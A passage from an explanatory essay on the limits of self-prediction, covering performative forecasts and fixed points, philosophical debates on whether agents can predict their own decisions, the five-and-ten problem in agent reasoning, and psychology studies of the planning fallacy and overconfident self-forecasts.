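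These theorems don't prevent a real predictor from being right about orbits, tides and most other things that don't depend on its predictions. The device in the table never makes a mistake about the sky. Someone planning a picnic doesn't need to know whether the universe will be in H, and Wolpert himself says that the limits often don't matter because we care only about certain quantities. He also proves that for any quantity there is some possible device that infers it, but a device can meet his definition by giving the right answer by accident, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could build it.

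### An experiment that contradicts its predictor

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, turn Wolpert's abstract result into a design for a laboratory experiment. They consider any deterministic program that reads a description of an experiment and always forecasts, within a stated time, the first bit the experiment will record. Assuming that an experiment can run this program and use its forecast to choose one of its own settings before the final measurement, they prove that for every such program, some experiment will record the opposite of its forecast.

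The experiment has to give the program a description of the experiment itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that this is possible. The experiment runs the program on that description, receives the forecast b, and records 1 − b.

Wani and colleagues propose making a forecast fail using one photon in an interferometer, an instrument that splits light between two paths and then recombines it. Shifting the phase of the light on one path by half a cycle changes which of two detectors the photon reaches. A controller could wait for the forecast and then send the photon to the detector that was not forecast. The contradiction comes from this feedback rather than from quantum uncertainty, so a photon isn't essential.

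The experiment prevents only the program it contains from forecasting correctly. Another program with more time could run the first one, reverse its answer and forecast the experiment correctly, as long as its own forecast didn't feed into the controls. Wani and colleagues recommend designing equipment so that an analysis of a run can't affect that run's outcome. Engineers could still store the analysis and use it to set up later runs.

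### Would a coarser forecast help?

An agent can't escape the box's contradiction by ignoring fine detail, because the colour of the light is already a macrostate. An enormous number of arrangements of the box's atoms count as "flashing green". If the box's present macrostate includes the forecast it has received, the box follows a simple closed macro-law that the light will be the opposite colour to the one forecast. The agent can apply this law without microscopic data, but the law rules out a correct announcement of the colour.

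An even coarser forecast may stay true after the agent announces it. If the box reacts only to the names of colours, the agent can truthfully announce that one of the lights will flash, but nobody will learn from this which one.

The agent can also use the macro-law to make conditional forecasts. If it announces red, the light will be green, and if it announces green, the light will be red. Both forecasts are correct as long as the agent doesn't feed them to the box as predictions. An agent that wants a green light can therefore use the coarse model to work out that it should announce red, even though it can't truthfully announce green.

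Announcing a probability may not help either. Suppose the box flashes red if the announced probability of green is 50 per cent or more, and green otherwise. Any announcement of 50 per cent or more makes the true probability of green 0, and any lower announcement makes it 100 per cent, so no announcement is correct.

The result is different if the box's behaviour changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose the box uses a source of chance to flash green with probability 1 − p when the agent announces that the probability of green is p. An announcement of 50 per cent is then correct, but it is no more informative than a forecast of a coin toss.

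### Forecasts that come true when announced

A forecast that comes true when it is announced and acted on is called a fixed point. Economists once had reason to doubt that a public forecast could be one. If a forecaster adjusted a forecast for the public's reaction, the public would react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani describe in *Reflexive Prediction* how this regress led people to believe that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

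*The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), by the same two economists, showed that the regress does not prove this. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts in the same year. Both rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single quantity between 0 and 1, the theorem implies that if f is continuous and its values stay in that range, then f(p) = p for at least one p.

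For one quantity, the proof uses f(p) − p, the difference between the outcome and the forecast. The difference is at least 0 at p = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 at p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. Since f is continuous, the difference must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and the outcome then matches the forecast.

Suppose a radio station announces what share of a town's drivers will take the bridge instead of the tunnel. Some drivers avoid the bridge if they expect it to be busy, so when the station announces a share p, the actual share is

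f(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p.

The correct announcement satisfies p = 0.7 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.7 and p = 0.5. If the station says that half the drivers will take the bridge, half of them will.

In this example, the regress leads to the right answer. If the station announces 70 per cent, only 42 per cent take the bridge. If it announces 42 per cent the next day, 53.2 per cent do. Repeating this gives 48.7 per cent and then 50.5 per cent, with each error 0.4 times the size of the one before and in the opposite direction. A station that knows f can solve the equation directly.

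If drivers react more strongly, repeated adjustment can fail to find a correct forecast even though one exists. Suppose f(p) = 1.5 − 2p, with values above 1 counted as 1 and values below 0 counted as 0. An announcement of 50 per cent is again correct. But if a station starts by announcing 60 per cent and then announces the previous day's result each day, the share of drivers taking the bridge will be 30 per cent, then 90 per cent, then 0, and will then alternate between 100 per cent and 0.

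### Why a crowd can be easier to forecast than one box

A reaction that jumps at a threshold may have no fixed point. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers take the bridge if the station announces less than 50 per cent, and 20 per cent take it if the station announces 50 per cent or more. A correct forecast would have to be 80 or 20 per cent, but announcing 80 per cent produces 20, and announcing 20 per cent produces 80. The station's best option is to announce 50 per cent and be wrong by 30 percentage points.

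The difference between the smooth reaction and the jump can come entirely from how much the drivers' personal limits vary. Suppose 30 per cent of drivers always take the bridge, 30 per cent never do, and each of the other 40 per cent takes it only if the announced share, p, is below a personal limit. If those limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fraction 1 − p of these drivers have limits above p. The share on the bridge is then 0.3 + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is the smooth reaction in the first example.

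Now suppose 20 per cent always take the bridge, 20 per cent never do, and the other 60 per cent all have a limit of 50 per cent. That 60 per cent switch at once, which gives the jump from 80 to 20 per cent.

In both towns, each driver who responds to the forecast switches abruptly, much as the box does. In the first town, drivers switch at different forecast levels, so the total changes smoothly and has a fixed point. Coarse-graining helps here because the station can correctly announce the total without forecasting what any particular driver will do.

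The number of drivers is finite, so their reaction can't be perfectly continuous. This matters little if the drivers have different limits. With 1,000 such drivers, the share on the bridge changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and some announcement is always correct to within one step.

Even if a fixed point exists, the station has to know how drivers will react to its announcement in order to find it. If the true reaction is 0.75 − 0.4p but the station believes it is 0.7 − 0.4p, it will announce 50 per cent and see 55 per cent.

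Economies may be harder to forecast than traffic. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's investigation with a model of markets under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence the outcomes. The argument draws on outcome indistinguishability, a standard under which forecasts are good if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes generated according to the forecasts.

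A forecaster can pass some tests of this sort even if every forecast is badly wrong. In the town where drivers all switch at once, the station could toss a coin each day to decide whether to announce 49 or 50 per cent. The announcements would average 49.5 per cent. The share on the bridge would be 80 per cent on about half the days and 20 per cent on the others, averaging about 50 per cent. The station would pass a test that compared only the averages, but its forecast would be wrong by at least 30 percentage points every day and of little use to someone deciding which route to take.

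### When several forecasts would come true

Some reactions have more than one fixed point. Suppose a respected analyst announces the probability p that a bank will fail this week. Customers who think failure is likely withdraw their money, so the announcement changes the true probability to

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Announcements of 0, 50 and 100 per cent are all correct. The bank will survive if the analyst announces that it is safe and fail if the analyst announces that it will fail.

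Accuracy alone doesn't determine which announcement the analyst should make. The Brier score adds the squared errors for the two outcomes, failure and survival. Announcing 0 or 100 per cent gives a perfect score of 0, while announcing 50 per cent gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. An analyst who cares only about the score would avoid 50 per cent but have no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it.

The same problem arises for AI systems that make forecasts. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider a system that tries to maximize its accuracy score while its predictions influence the world. They define a fixed point as a prediction that matches the system's beliefs about the world once it has made that prediction. If there are several fixed points, the choice between them has consequences that the accuracy score doesn't measure.

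Ismael's simplest example of a self-fulfilling answer uses the predictor with a display. Someone asks the predictor, "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Whatever it displays will be correct, so it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers. Ismael thinks an agent's decisions are self-fulfilling forecasts in much the same way.

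## Can an agent know its decision before making it?

People who know an agent well can sometimes forecast what it will decide. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in the journal *Mind* in 1960 that telling the agent this forecast doesn't necessarily let it know its decision in advance, because the agent might not be right to accept a forecast that is correct for an onlooker.

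### A forecast that binds only the onlookers

MacKay (1960) gives a short version of the argument in *Man as a Mechanism*. Suppose a super-scientist can observe everything in a man's brain and calculate what it will do next. The scientist writes down a description of the part that controls breathing and shows it to the man. Reading it may excite him and change his breathing, but the scientist can allow for that in advance and find a description that will still be correct when he reads it.

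MacKay argues that the scientist can't do this for the part of the brain that will store the man's belief in the description. That part is blank until the man believes what he reads. A description of that part as blank is correct as long as the scientist keeps it private, but it would become out of date if the man believed it.

The scientist could instead describe the state the man's brain will be in once he believes the description. According to *Grice's "Indeterminacy"* (JLS, 2011), a blog post that draws on an article by C. Tinker, MacKay accepted that such a forecast was possible. He replied that the man would be right to believe the forecast but not wrong to disbelieve it, because if he disbelieved it, his brain would not be in the state it describes.

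MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, uses "unconditional assent" for assent to which people are logically committed, whether they like it or not, once they accept a claim's theory and data. Anyone who accepts the theory and data behind an eclipse forecast is committed to the forecast in this way, because the eclipse will happen whatever they believe.

Suppose a scientist forecasts that Ann will take the train to work and not the bus. Whether she must accept the forecast depends on how she would react to it.

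| Ann's reaction to the forecast | If she believes it | If she disbelieves it | Must she accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | Train | Train | Yes |
| She goes along with it only if convinced | Train | Bus | No, because disbelieving it would also be correct |
| She does the opposite of what she expects | Bus | Train | No, because believing it would make it false |

MacKay thought that no forecast of a free decision could have the claim to the agent's assent described in the first row. This seems too strong, because his argument concerns a complete description of the brain, which has to include whether Ann believes the forecast. "Ann will take the train" is a much coarser forecast that leaves out her beliefs. If she takes the train every day and doesn't mind people knowing it, she has no more reason to reject this forecast than one about an eclipse.

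He also goes too far when he denies that a forecast like those in the other two rows is "the truth", on the ground that anyone would be right to believe the truth. A note that reads "Ann has not seen this note" is true until Ann sees it, even though she can never read it and correctly believe it.

JLS reports the philosopher William Hasker's objection that if the scientist can also predict that the man will believe the forecast, then the man can't actually disbelieve it, even though disbelieving it is logically possible. MacKay replied that Hasker had confused what a person is rationally obliged to believe with what he is psychologically able to believe. That is a fair defence, but it also shows that the argument proves little about freedom. MacKay's conclusion concerns what the agent is rationally obliged to accept, and it is compatible with there being only one decision the agent will in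 fact make.

### Is there a quicker way than deciding?

Even an agent that would go along with a correct forecast of its decision still has to get one. Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that no general method can forecast agents' decisions faster than the agents make them.

Lloyd treats an agent as a program that receives a question and answers yes or no. Without a time limit, the halting problem rules out a method that always works. With a deadline after which silence counts as "no", the answers are computable, but Lloyd shows that a general method must still sometimes take longer than the agent itself:

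1. Suppose a predictor can forecast every agent's answer to every question within the time the agent is allowed.
2. Give each agent a number, and let these numbers also serve as questions.
3. Build a contrary agent that, when given the number k, asks the predictor how agent k will answer question k, and then gives the opposite answer.
4. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrary agent also meets the deadline and has a number of its own.
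5. Give the contrary agent that number. It obtains the forecast of its own answer and gives the opposite one.

The predictor is therefore wrong or too slow in at least one case. Lloyd notes that an outsider can compute the contrary agent's answers in roughly the square of the number of steps allowed, so a much faster computer could still finish first.

Lloyd's proof guarantees only that some decisions are hard to predict, so it doesn't support his inference that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. He himself says that many decisions are predictable. His example is lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe where he and his wife went for years. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that he might choose anything, but his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

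She remembered the earlier lunches, so she didn't need to simulate his brain. Lloyd could have remembered them too. Yet under the test he proposes, an agent that can reason and model itself is lying if it says it can predict its own decisions. He could honestly have answered that he could predict some of his decisions.

Ismael argues instead that the lack of a shortcut doesn't matter, because an agent that had one could respond to its result by doing something else. Suppose a device takes one second to predict that a diner will choose the fish after ten minutes' thought, and she sees the prediction. The device has calculated what she would do without its help, but the prediction gives her new information that may affect her decision. Ismael says that even a solution to the halting problem wouldn't change this.

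In *The Open Universe*, Ismael describes someone who goes back and forth all night over a big decision and settles on the cautious choice. When their partner says, "Oh, I knew you'd do that", they angrily do the opposite. The forecast failed because the person heard it, not because the partner lacked information about the person's character.

Ismael is right that a shortcut wouldn't guarantee foreknowledge, but she goes too far when she writes that the inability to predict one's decision "has nothing to do with" the lack of a faster method. A chess player looking for the best move has no wish to defy a forecast. If a device correctly told her which move she would settle on after an hour, she would probably play it at once. She doesn't know her move in advance because she hasn't yet done the analysis, and a shortcut would help with that. Lloyd's explanation therefore applies to her, even though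 Ismael's applies to the angry partner.

### A decision as a forecast the agent can set

According to Ismael, the same interference that spoils some forecasts gives an agent a special kind of knowledge of its own decisions. Other people have to work out what the agent will decide, but the agent can settle it by deciding. The agent can't get the answer wrong, just as the predictor can't be wrong about what it is about to display, so the agent doesn't need evidence before it decides.

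Ismael uses this to answer the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's question about the difference between "I'm going to be sick" and "I'm going to go for a walk". The first is a forecast based on symptoms, while the second expresses an intention that helps to make the statement true.

Weakness of will means that predicting a decision is different from predicting the action decided on. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to get up at six tomorrow to go running. In the past, she has got up at six on 70 per cent of the mornings when she had decided to and on 10 per cent of the others. She can make "I have decided to get up at six" true whenever she likes, but she can't do the same for "I will get up at six", which is only 70 per cent likely once she has decided.

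Ismael anticipates this. She says that people always decide what they decide but don't always do it. Her own decisions about waking up and exercise, she says, are less effective than her decision to raise her hand, because she is prone to failures of will. She writes that decisions "feed into prediction, without being constrained by it", and advises treating a decision as a variable the agent can set, then forecasting the action from the decision and the agent's record of carrying out such decisions.

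The account works less well when the agent has a very poor record of carrying out its decisions. A smoker who has decided to quit twenty times and failed every time can decide again tonight, but his decision is almost no evidence that he will stop. If he is certain that he will be smoking tomorrow, he may only have wished to quit, not decided to. So an agent may not be entirely free even in what it decides, because deciding seems to require some expectation that the decision will have an effect.

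### Can a deliberating agent assign probabilities to its options?

The woman may also have a view about what she will decide before she decides it. Philosophers disagree about whether she can rationally express that view as a probability while she is deliberating. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that she can't, and Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One argument starts from the idea that a person's probability for an event is the rate at which she would bet on it. If she would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, her probability of rain is 30 per cent. This method fails when she can decide whether the event happens.

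Suppose Maya is choosing between a concert, which is worth 10 dollars to her, and an evening at home, which is worth 8. Someone offers to sell her a betting ticket that pays a prize if she stays at home. The most she should pay for it depends on what she would do once she had the ticket.

| Prize for staying at home | Value of home plus prize | What she does with the ticket | Most she should pay | Apparent probability of staying at home |
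|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 9 dollars | Goes to the concert | Nothing | 0% |
| 4 dollars | 12 dollars | Stays at home | 2 dollars | 50% |
| 20 dollars | 28 dollars | Stays at home | 18 dollars | 90% |

In the second row, the ticket lets her have an evening worth 12 dollars instead of 10, so it is worth 2 dollars to her. That is half the prize, which would normally indicate a probability of 50 per cent. But the calculation doesn't use her expectations about the evening, and the apparent probability changes with the size of the prize.

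The figures also don't add up to 100 per cent, as probabilities should. If a ticket paid 4 dollars for going to the concert, Maya should be willing to pay up to 4 dollars for it, because she could buy it, go, and collect. Her apparent probabilities would then be 100 per cent for the concert and 50 per cent for staying at home. Levi and Spohn conclude that if probabilities are betting rates, a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own options.

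Spohn adds that such probabilities would be useless. Maya should go to the concert because 10 is more than 8, however likely she thinks she is to go. Levi raises a different problem for an agent that is certain it will choose rationally. If Maya knows that the concert is better and is certain that she will act on this, she is certain that she won't stay at home. Staying at home then no longer counts as something she might do, so she has nothing to choose between.

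The philosopher James Joyce replied in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) that the betting argument relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. The reply seems right. A large, hot thermometer warms a thimble of cold water and so gives a false reading, but the water still had a temperature beforehand. Similarly, offering Maya a bet on her own action changes her reasons for acting. That makes bets a bad way to measure her expectation, but it doesn't show that she has none.

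Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), also examined the arguments from betting and from uselessness and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), arguing that an agent can rationally assign probabilities to its options while deliberating about them.

If an agent can't assign probabilities to its own choices before making them, it also can't assign probabilities to events that depend on those choices. Maya's parking space will be free tonight if she drives to the concert, but not if she stays at home. If she can't have a probability for going, she can't have one for the space being free, so she can't answer a neighbour who asks about it until she decides. In practice, she could say that it will probably be free.

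An agent's expectations about its own choice are sometimes relevant to that choice. In a well-known example by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already chosen the city by predicting, very reliably, where the man will be. If the man thinks he is 90 per cent likely to go to Aleppo, he should think Death is about 90 per cent likely to be there, which is a reason to stay in Damascus. But as he becomes more inclined to stay, Damascus looks more dangerous. His probability for his own act has some use here because it is evidence about where Death will be.

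Such cases are unusual. Maya's belief that she'll probably stay at home is no reason for her to stay at home, and Joyce agrees with Levi that an agent's beliefs about its own acts don't justify those acts. But he thinks, as Ismael does, that an agent's beliefs about its decisions are self-fulfilling and help to explain how a decision leads to action. Levi's worry about certainty remains, and it becomes serious for an agent that knows its own program.

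### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program and the rules of its small world, where it keeps whichever bill it takes. It should obviously take the ten.

An agent that calculates with conditional probabilities can't compare two actions if it is certain that it won't take one of them. The probability of B given A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain that it won't take the five, the probability of taking it is 0. The probability of any outcome given that it takes the five is then 0/0, which is undefined.

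The other difficulty is stranger, because it can make the agent take the five. Suppose the agent works by proving statements about itself. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Now consider the following statement, P:

If I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0.

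The second half looks plainly false. But in standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "if I take the ten I get 0" is true if the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent can therefore reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that my search will find.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, I will then take the five.
3. I will get 5, so the first half of P is true.
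4. I won't take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

So far, this reasoning shows only that if P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So there is a proof of P, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the five because it has proved that the ten would pay nothing, but the proof is valid only because the agent takes the five.

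More thought doesn't help, since the agent has made no logical mistake. Experience won't correct the agent either, because it never takes the ten and sees what happens.

The problem arises partly because the agent takes the ten by default, but a proof can make it switch to the five. An agent that instead looks for any proof about both payoffs, starting with the shortest, will take the ten in this simple world because the correct proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

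Giving the agent some doubt about what it will do avoids dividing by zero, but its forecasts may still be bad. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left-hand path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, regardless of where the right-hand path leads, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things.

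Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, at times it can't predict. It will then sometimes take the ten and learn that doing so pays ten. This works for the two bills but not for every decision. Suppose the agent is applying for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its program. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but if the agent made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire it. The results of random thefts would therefore mislead the agent about what would happen if it adopted that policy.

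People don't have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the ten can still see that the five would get her five dollars. She seems to use a conditional forecast like the one for the heated room, varying the action and keeping the rest of the model the same. The rule "you get what you take" gives ten dollars for the ten, whatever she knows about herself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this assumes the world is already divided into an agent and everything else, and they consider making that division most of the work. Their example shows that an agent has to keep what it knows about its decision separate from its forecasts of what each action would bring about. It doesn't show that an agent can't know its decision in advance and still choose well.

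### Are the other actions really possible?

To compare two actions, an agent has to treat both as possible. In a deterministic world, the present microstate allows only one of them. The philosopher Christian List argued in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2014) that both can still be possible, because actions are described at a coarser level than microstates.

Suppose a diner is hungry, likes both fish and curry, and has not yet decided. Many microstates of her brain and surroundings fit this description. Each leads to only one meal, but some lead to the fish and others to the curry. List says that only one future is physically possible for her, but that both choices are "agentially possible", meaning consistent with her state as an agent. He argues that we should use this second sense when we ask what she can do, since our best theories of human behaviour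 describe people in terms of beliefs, desires and options rather than particles.

This resembles the four-state cycle, where "low" can be followed by either low or high. An obvious objection is that such openness is only ignorance. Someone who sees "low" doesn't know which state the system is in, so two outcomes fit, but they don't conclude that the system is free to choose.

List's partial answer is that agential possibility is an objective feature of a coarse-graining and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Laplace's intelligence would know which meal the diner was going to choose, but her agent-level state would still be consistent with both meals, because another microstate with the same agent-level description leads to the other meal. Laplace's intelligence would know that too.

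It is much less clear that having several possible continuations is what we mean when we say that someone could have done otherwise. Any description has several if it leaves out enough. "A man in a room" is consistent with his walking out, even if he is tied to a chair. List therefore has to say which description counts. He appeals to the best theory of behaviour, so whether someone could have done otherwise depends on how good that theory is. "A customer reading the menu" is consistent with many orders, while "Lloyd reading the menu at his usual restaurant" may be consistent with only one. But it would be odd to conclude that Lloyd was unable to order the soup, since he would have ordered it if he had wanted to.

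List also has to explain what makes the diner's choice her own. *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* presents this as a dilemma about the brain. If neural activity is deterministic, the person has no alternatives, and if there is a gap in the causes, the gap undermines the claim that the person is the author of the choice. List avoids the gap at the physical level, but a similar one appears at the level of the agent. If all the diner's beliefs and desires are consistent with either meal, then some microscopic detail that isn't among her reasons determines which one she chooses.

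An agent doesn't have to answer this question to make a decision. It needs a model that can take either the fish or the curry as an input and forecast what would follow from choosing it. Both forecasts can be accurate even if the agent was only ever going to choose one of the dishes.

### Professor Procrastinate

Most plans depend on decisions the agent will make later, as well as the one it is making now. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) contains a famous example. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, and an editor asks him to do it. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. He is able to write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, the editor will ask someone less qualified who will finish it.

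Jackson and Pargetter conclude that Procrastinate should decline, because they judge an action by what would actually happen if the agent took it. Possibilists disagree, because they judge it by the best course the agent could follow. He could accept and then write the review, so they say that he should accept.

Whether he should accept depends on how likely he thinks he is to finish. Suppose, for illustration, that his review would be worth 10, the other reviewer's 6, and no review 0. If he expects to finish with probability q, accepting is worth 10q on average, so he should accept only if q is more than 0.6. If he has finished two of the last ten reviews he agreed to write and has no reason to expect better this time, accepting is worth about 2 and declining 6.

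Possibilists can fairly complain that this lets him use his own laziness as an excuse. But he can be at fault for being unreliable and still be right to decline, given that he is. Jackson and Pargetter agree that he ought to accept and write the review, taken as a whole, but deny that he ought to accept. These claims are consistent because the first compares complete courses of action, while the second is only about his reply to the editor, and no reply he sends today will make him write the review next month.

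He can't treat the reply in the same way. If he reasoned "I always say yes, so I will say yes this time", he would be predicting something that is up to him, and he would still have to decide what to say. He has to predict next month's writing mostly from evidence, much as he would predict another person's.

The two aren't fully separate, because what he does now can change what he will do later. Suppose he could accept and also promise a colleague a draft by Friday, an inconvenience he values at −1. If the promise would raise his chance of finishing to 80 per cent, this option is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, which is better than declining, so he should accept and make the promise. But he needs some evidence for the 80 per cent, such as drafts he has finished after making similar promises, because he probably felt just as confident that this time would be different when he accepted the other reviews.

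## How accurate are agents' forecasts of their own behaviour?

An agent can forecast its own behaviour by picturing in detail how it will go about a task, or by looking up what it did on similar occasions and expecting much the same. The second method uses a coarse description of the agent, which leaves out its reasons, its mood and whatever is special about the present task. Professor Procrastinate would use it if he judged his chance of finishing a review from the last ten he agreed to write. Psychologists have compared both kinds of forecast with what people later did.

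### Students who finished late

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Four had not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only about 30 per cent of the students finished by their best-estimate date. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, the students predicted 48.6 days on average, still a week less than they took, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave.

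Students who expected to take longer than their classmates usually did, but nearly everyone was too optimistic. The correlation between the students' best estimates and their actual times was 0.77, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

A thesis is an unusual task, so a second study asked 104 students about two things they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay and mending a bicycle. The academic tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and the others took 9.2 instead of 5.0. These averages leave out tasks the students never finished. Students were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their forecasts, so they probably weren't just trying to make a good impression.

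On average, participants were 74 per cent certain of finishing the academic task by the time they predicted, but only 37 per cent did. A coarse record of past projects would have given a more accurate forecast. In a separate classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected, so someone who relied on that figure would have estimated about a one-in-three chance of being on time.

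*Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, reports that other researchers have since found the same tendency in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

### The plan, the record and the deadline

In a third study, Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while forecasting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were plans for the task. Only 7 per cent were about past experience, mostly successes. The students gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own past lateness than for a friend's.

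The fourth study lets us check whether the students' past record would have given them a more accurate date. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students either one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. The students said they usually finished similar assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline. The third column of the table shows the forecast based on that record.

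| Deadline | Students' own forecast | Deadline minus 1.3 days | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.9 days | 5.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 14 days | 7.9 days | 12.7 days | 9.1 days |

The students' own forecasts were too early, but forecasts based on their record would have been too late, with an error about three times as large. Buehler and colleagues don't know why the students finished so much sooner than they remembered doing before. Their memories may have been wrong, or the assignment may have been unlike the earlier ones.

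The deadline is a coarse variable that contains no information about the student, but it ranked finishing times better than the students' own forecasts did. For the 62 students in the second study whose academic task had an external deadline, the deadline's correlation with finishing time was 0.82. The correlation between predicted and actual times for academic tasks was 0.36. The gap was smaller in the third study, at 0.91 for deadlines and 0.81 for predictions. To turn a deadline into a forecast, an agent also has to know how long before deadlines it usually finishes, and this is where the record failed in the fourth study.

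### Predicted and actual generosity

People also tend to forecast that they will behave better than others. Epley and Dunning tested whether this is because people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else in *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000). Dunning gives figures from their experiments in *The paradox of knowing* (2013). In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

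| Behaviour | Forecast for self | Forecast for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

People's forecasts of their own behaviour were too high by 23 to 40 percentage points, and their forecasts of other people's behaviour by 3 to 13. If 83 per cent of students said they would buy a daffodil and only 43 per cent did, at least 40 per cent made a wrong forecast. Someone who knew nothing about the students and forecast "no" for all of them would have been wrong about 43 per cent, which is only slightly more than that minimum.

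Epley and Dunning attributed part of the difference to how people use base rates (the share of people who do something). Their participants used base rates to forecast what others would do but were unwilling to apply them to themselves.

Other people have less of an advantage at telling who will act and who won't. In one of the voting studies, people predicted their own voting only slightly better than strangers who had five pieces of information about them. The correlation between forecast and behaviour was 0.51 for the self-forecasts and 0.48 for the strangers' forecasts.

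Self-forecasts also miss the effect of circumstances. Dunning describes an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. Students said they would be about 90 per cent likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected other people's helping to fall from 72 per cent when alone to 50 per cent in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50 per cent of students helped when alone and 23 per cent helped in a group. The forecasts for others were about 25 points too high in both situations, but the drop they predicted was close to the actual one.

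An agent needs to know that difference to arrange its circumstances so that it behaves well. In another experiment, people thought a service that monitored their spending would do almost nothing to help them keep to a budget, though they expected it to help others. But people randomly chosen to receive the service were about 11 per cent more likely to meet their goals.

The bias is not universal. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports three studies in which people from collectivist cultures, which emphasise obligations to a group, were generally more accurate about their own generosity. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from individualist countries such as Britain gave away many fewer sweets than they had forecast a week earlier, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many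 as forecast.

### Reference-class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, distinguished forecasts based on the details of a case from forecasts based on how similar cases turned out. Reference-class forecasting turns the second kind into a procedure:

1. Choose a class of past cases similar to the present one.
2. Find out how each of them turned out.
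3. Take the forecast from those outcomes, for example from their median.
4. Adjust it only if there is good evidence that the present case is different.

Suppose Nadia thinks she can write a report in 6 working days. Her last ten reports took 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15 and 20 days. The median is 10 days, and only one of the ten took as few as 6. To promise a date she will meet nine times out of ten, she should allow 15 days. The past times already include the illnesses and interruptions she failed to foresee, so she doesn't have to guess what will go wrong this time.

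The first step, choosing a reference class, is difficult because a broad class hides differences that matter and a narrow one contains too few cases to show a pattern. Suppose that three of the ten reports had a co-author and took 12, 15 and 20 days, and that the new one also has a co-author. The median for this class is 15 days instead of 10, but it is based on only three cases. If Nadia also requires the same co-author and subject, she may have no cases left. Choosing a reference class is a kind of coarse-graining, since the forecaster treats all the cases in it as alike.

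A forecaster who wants an early completion date can also choose a reference class that supports one. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who blames last weekend's unfinished work on a visit from his in-laws. Since they aren't coming this weekend, he thinks last weekend isn't a guide to this one. Choosing the class before looking at the outcomes makes this kind of selection harder.

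The essay *Planning Fallacy* is too confident in its advice, which is to ask how long similar projects took and ignore everything special about the present one. It says the result will sound hideously long, but "This answer is true. Deal with it." In the fourth study by Buehler and colleagues, a student who followed this advice would on average have made a worse forecast than by trusting the plan.

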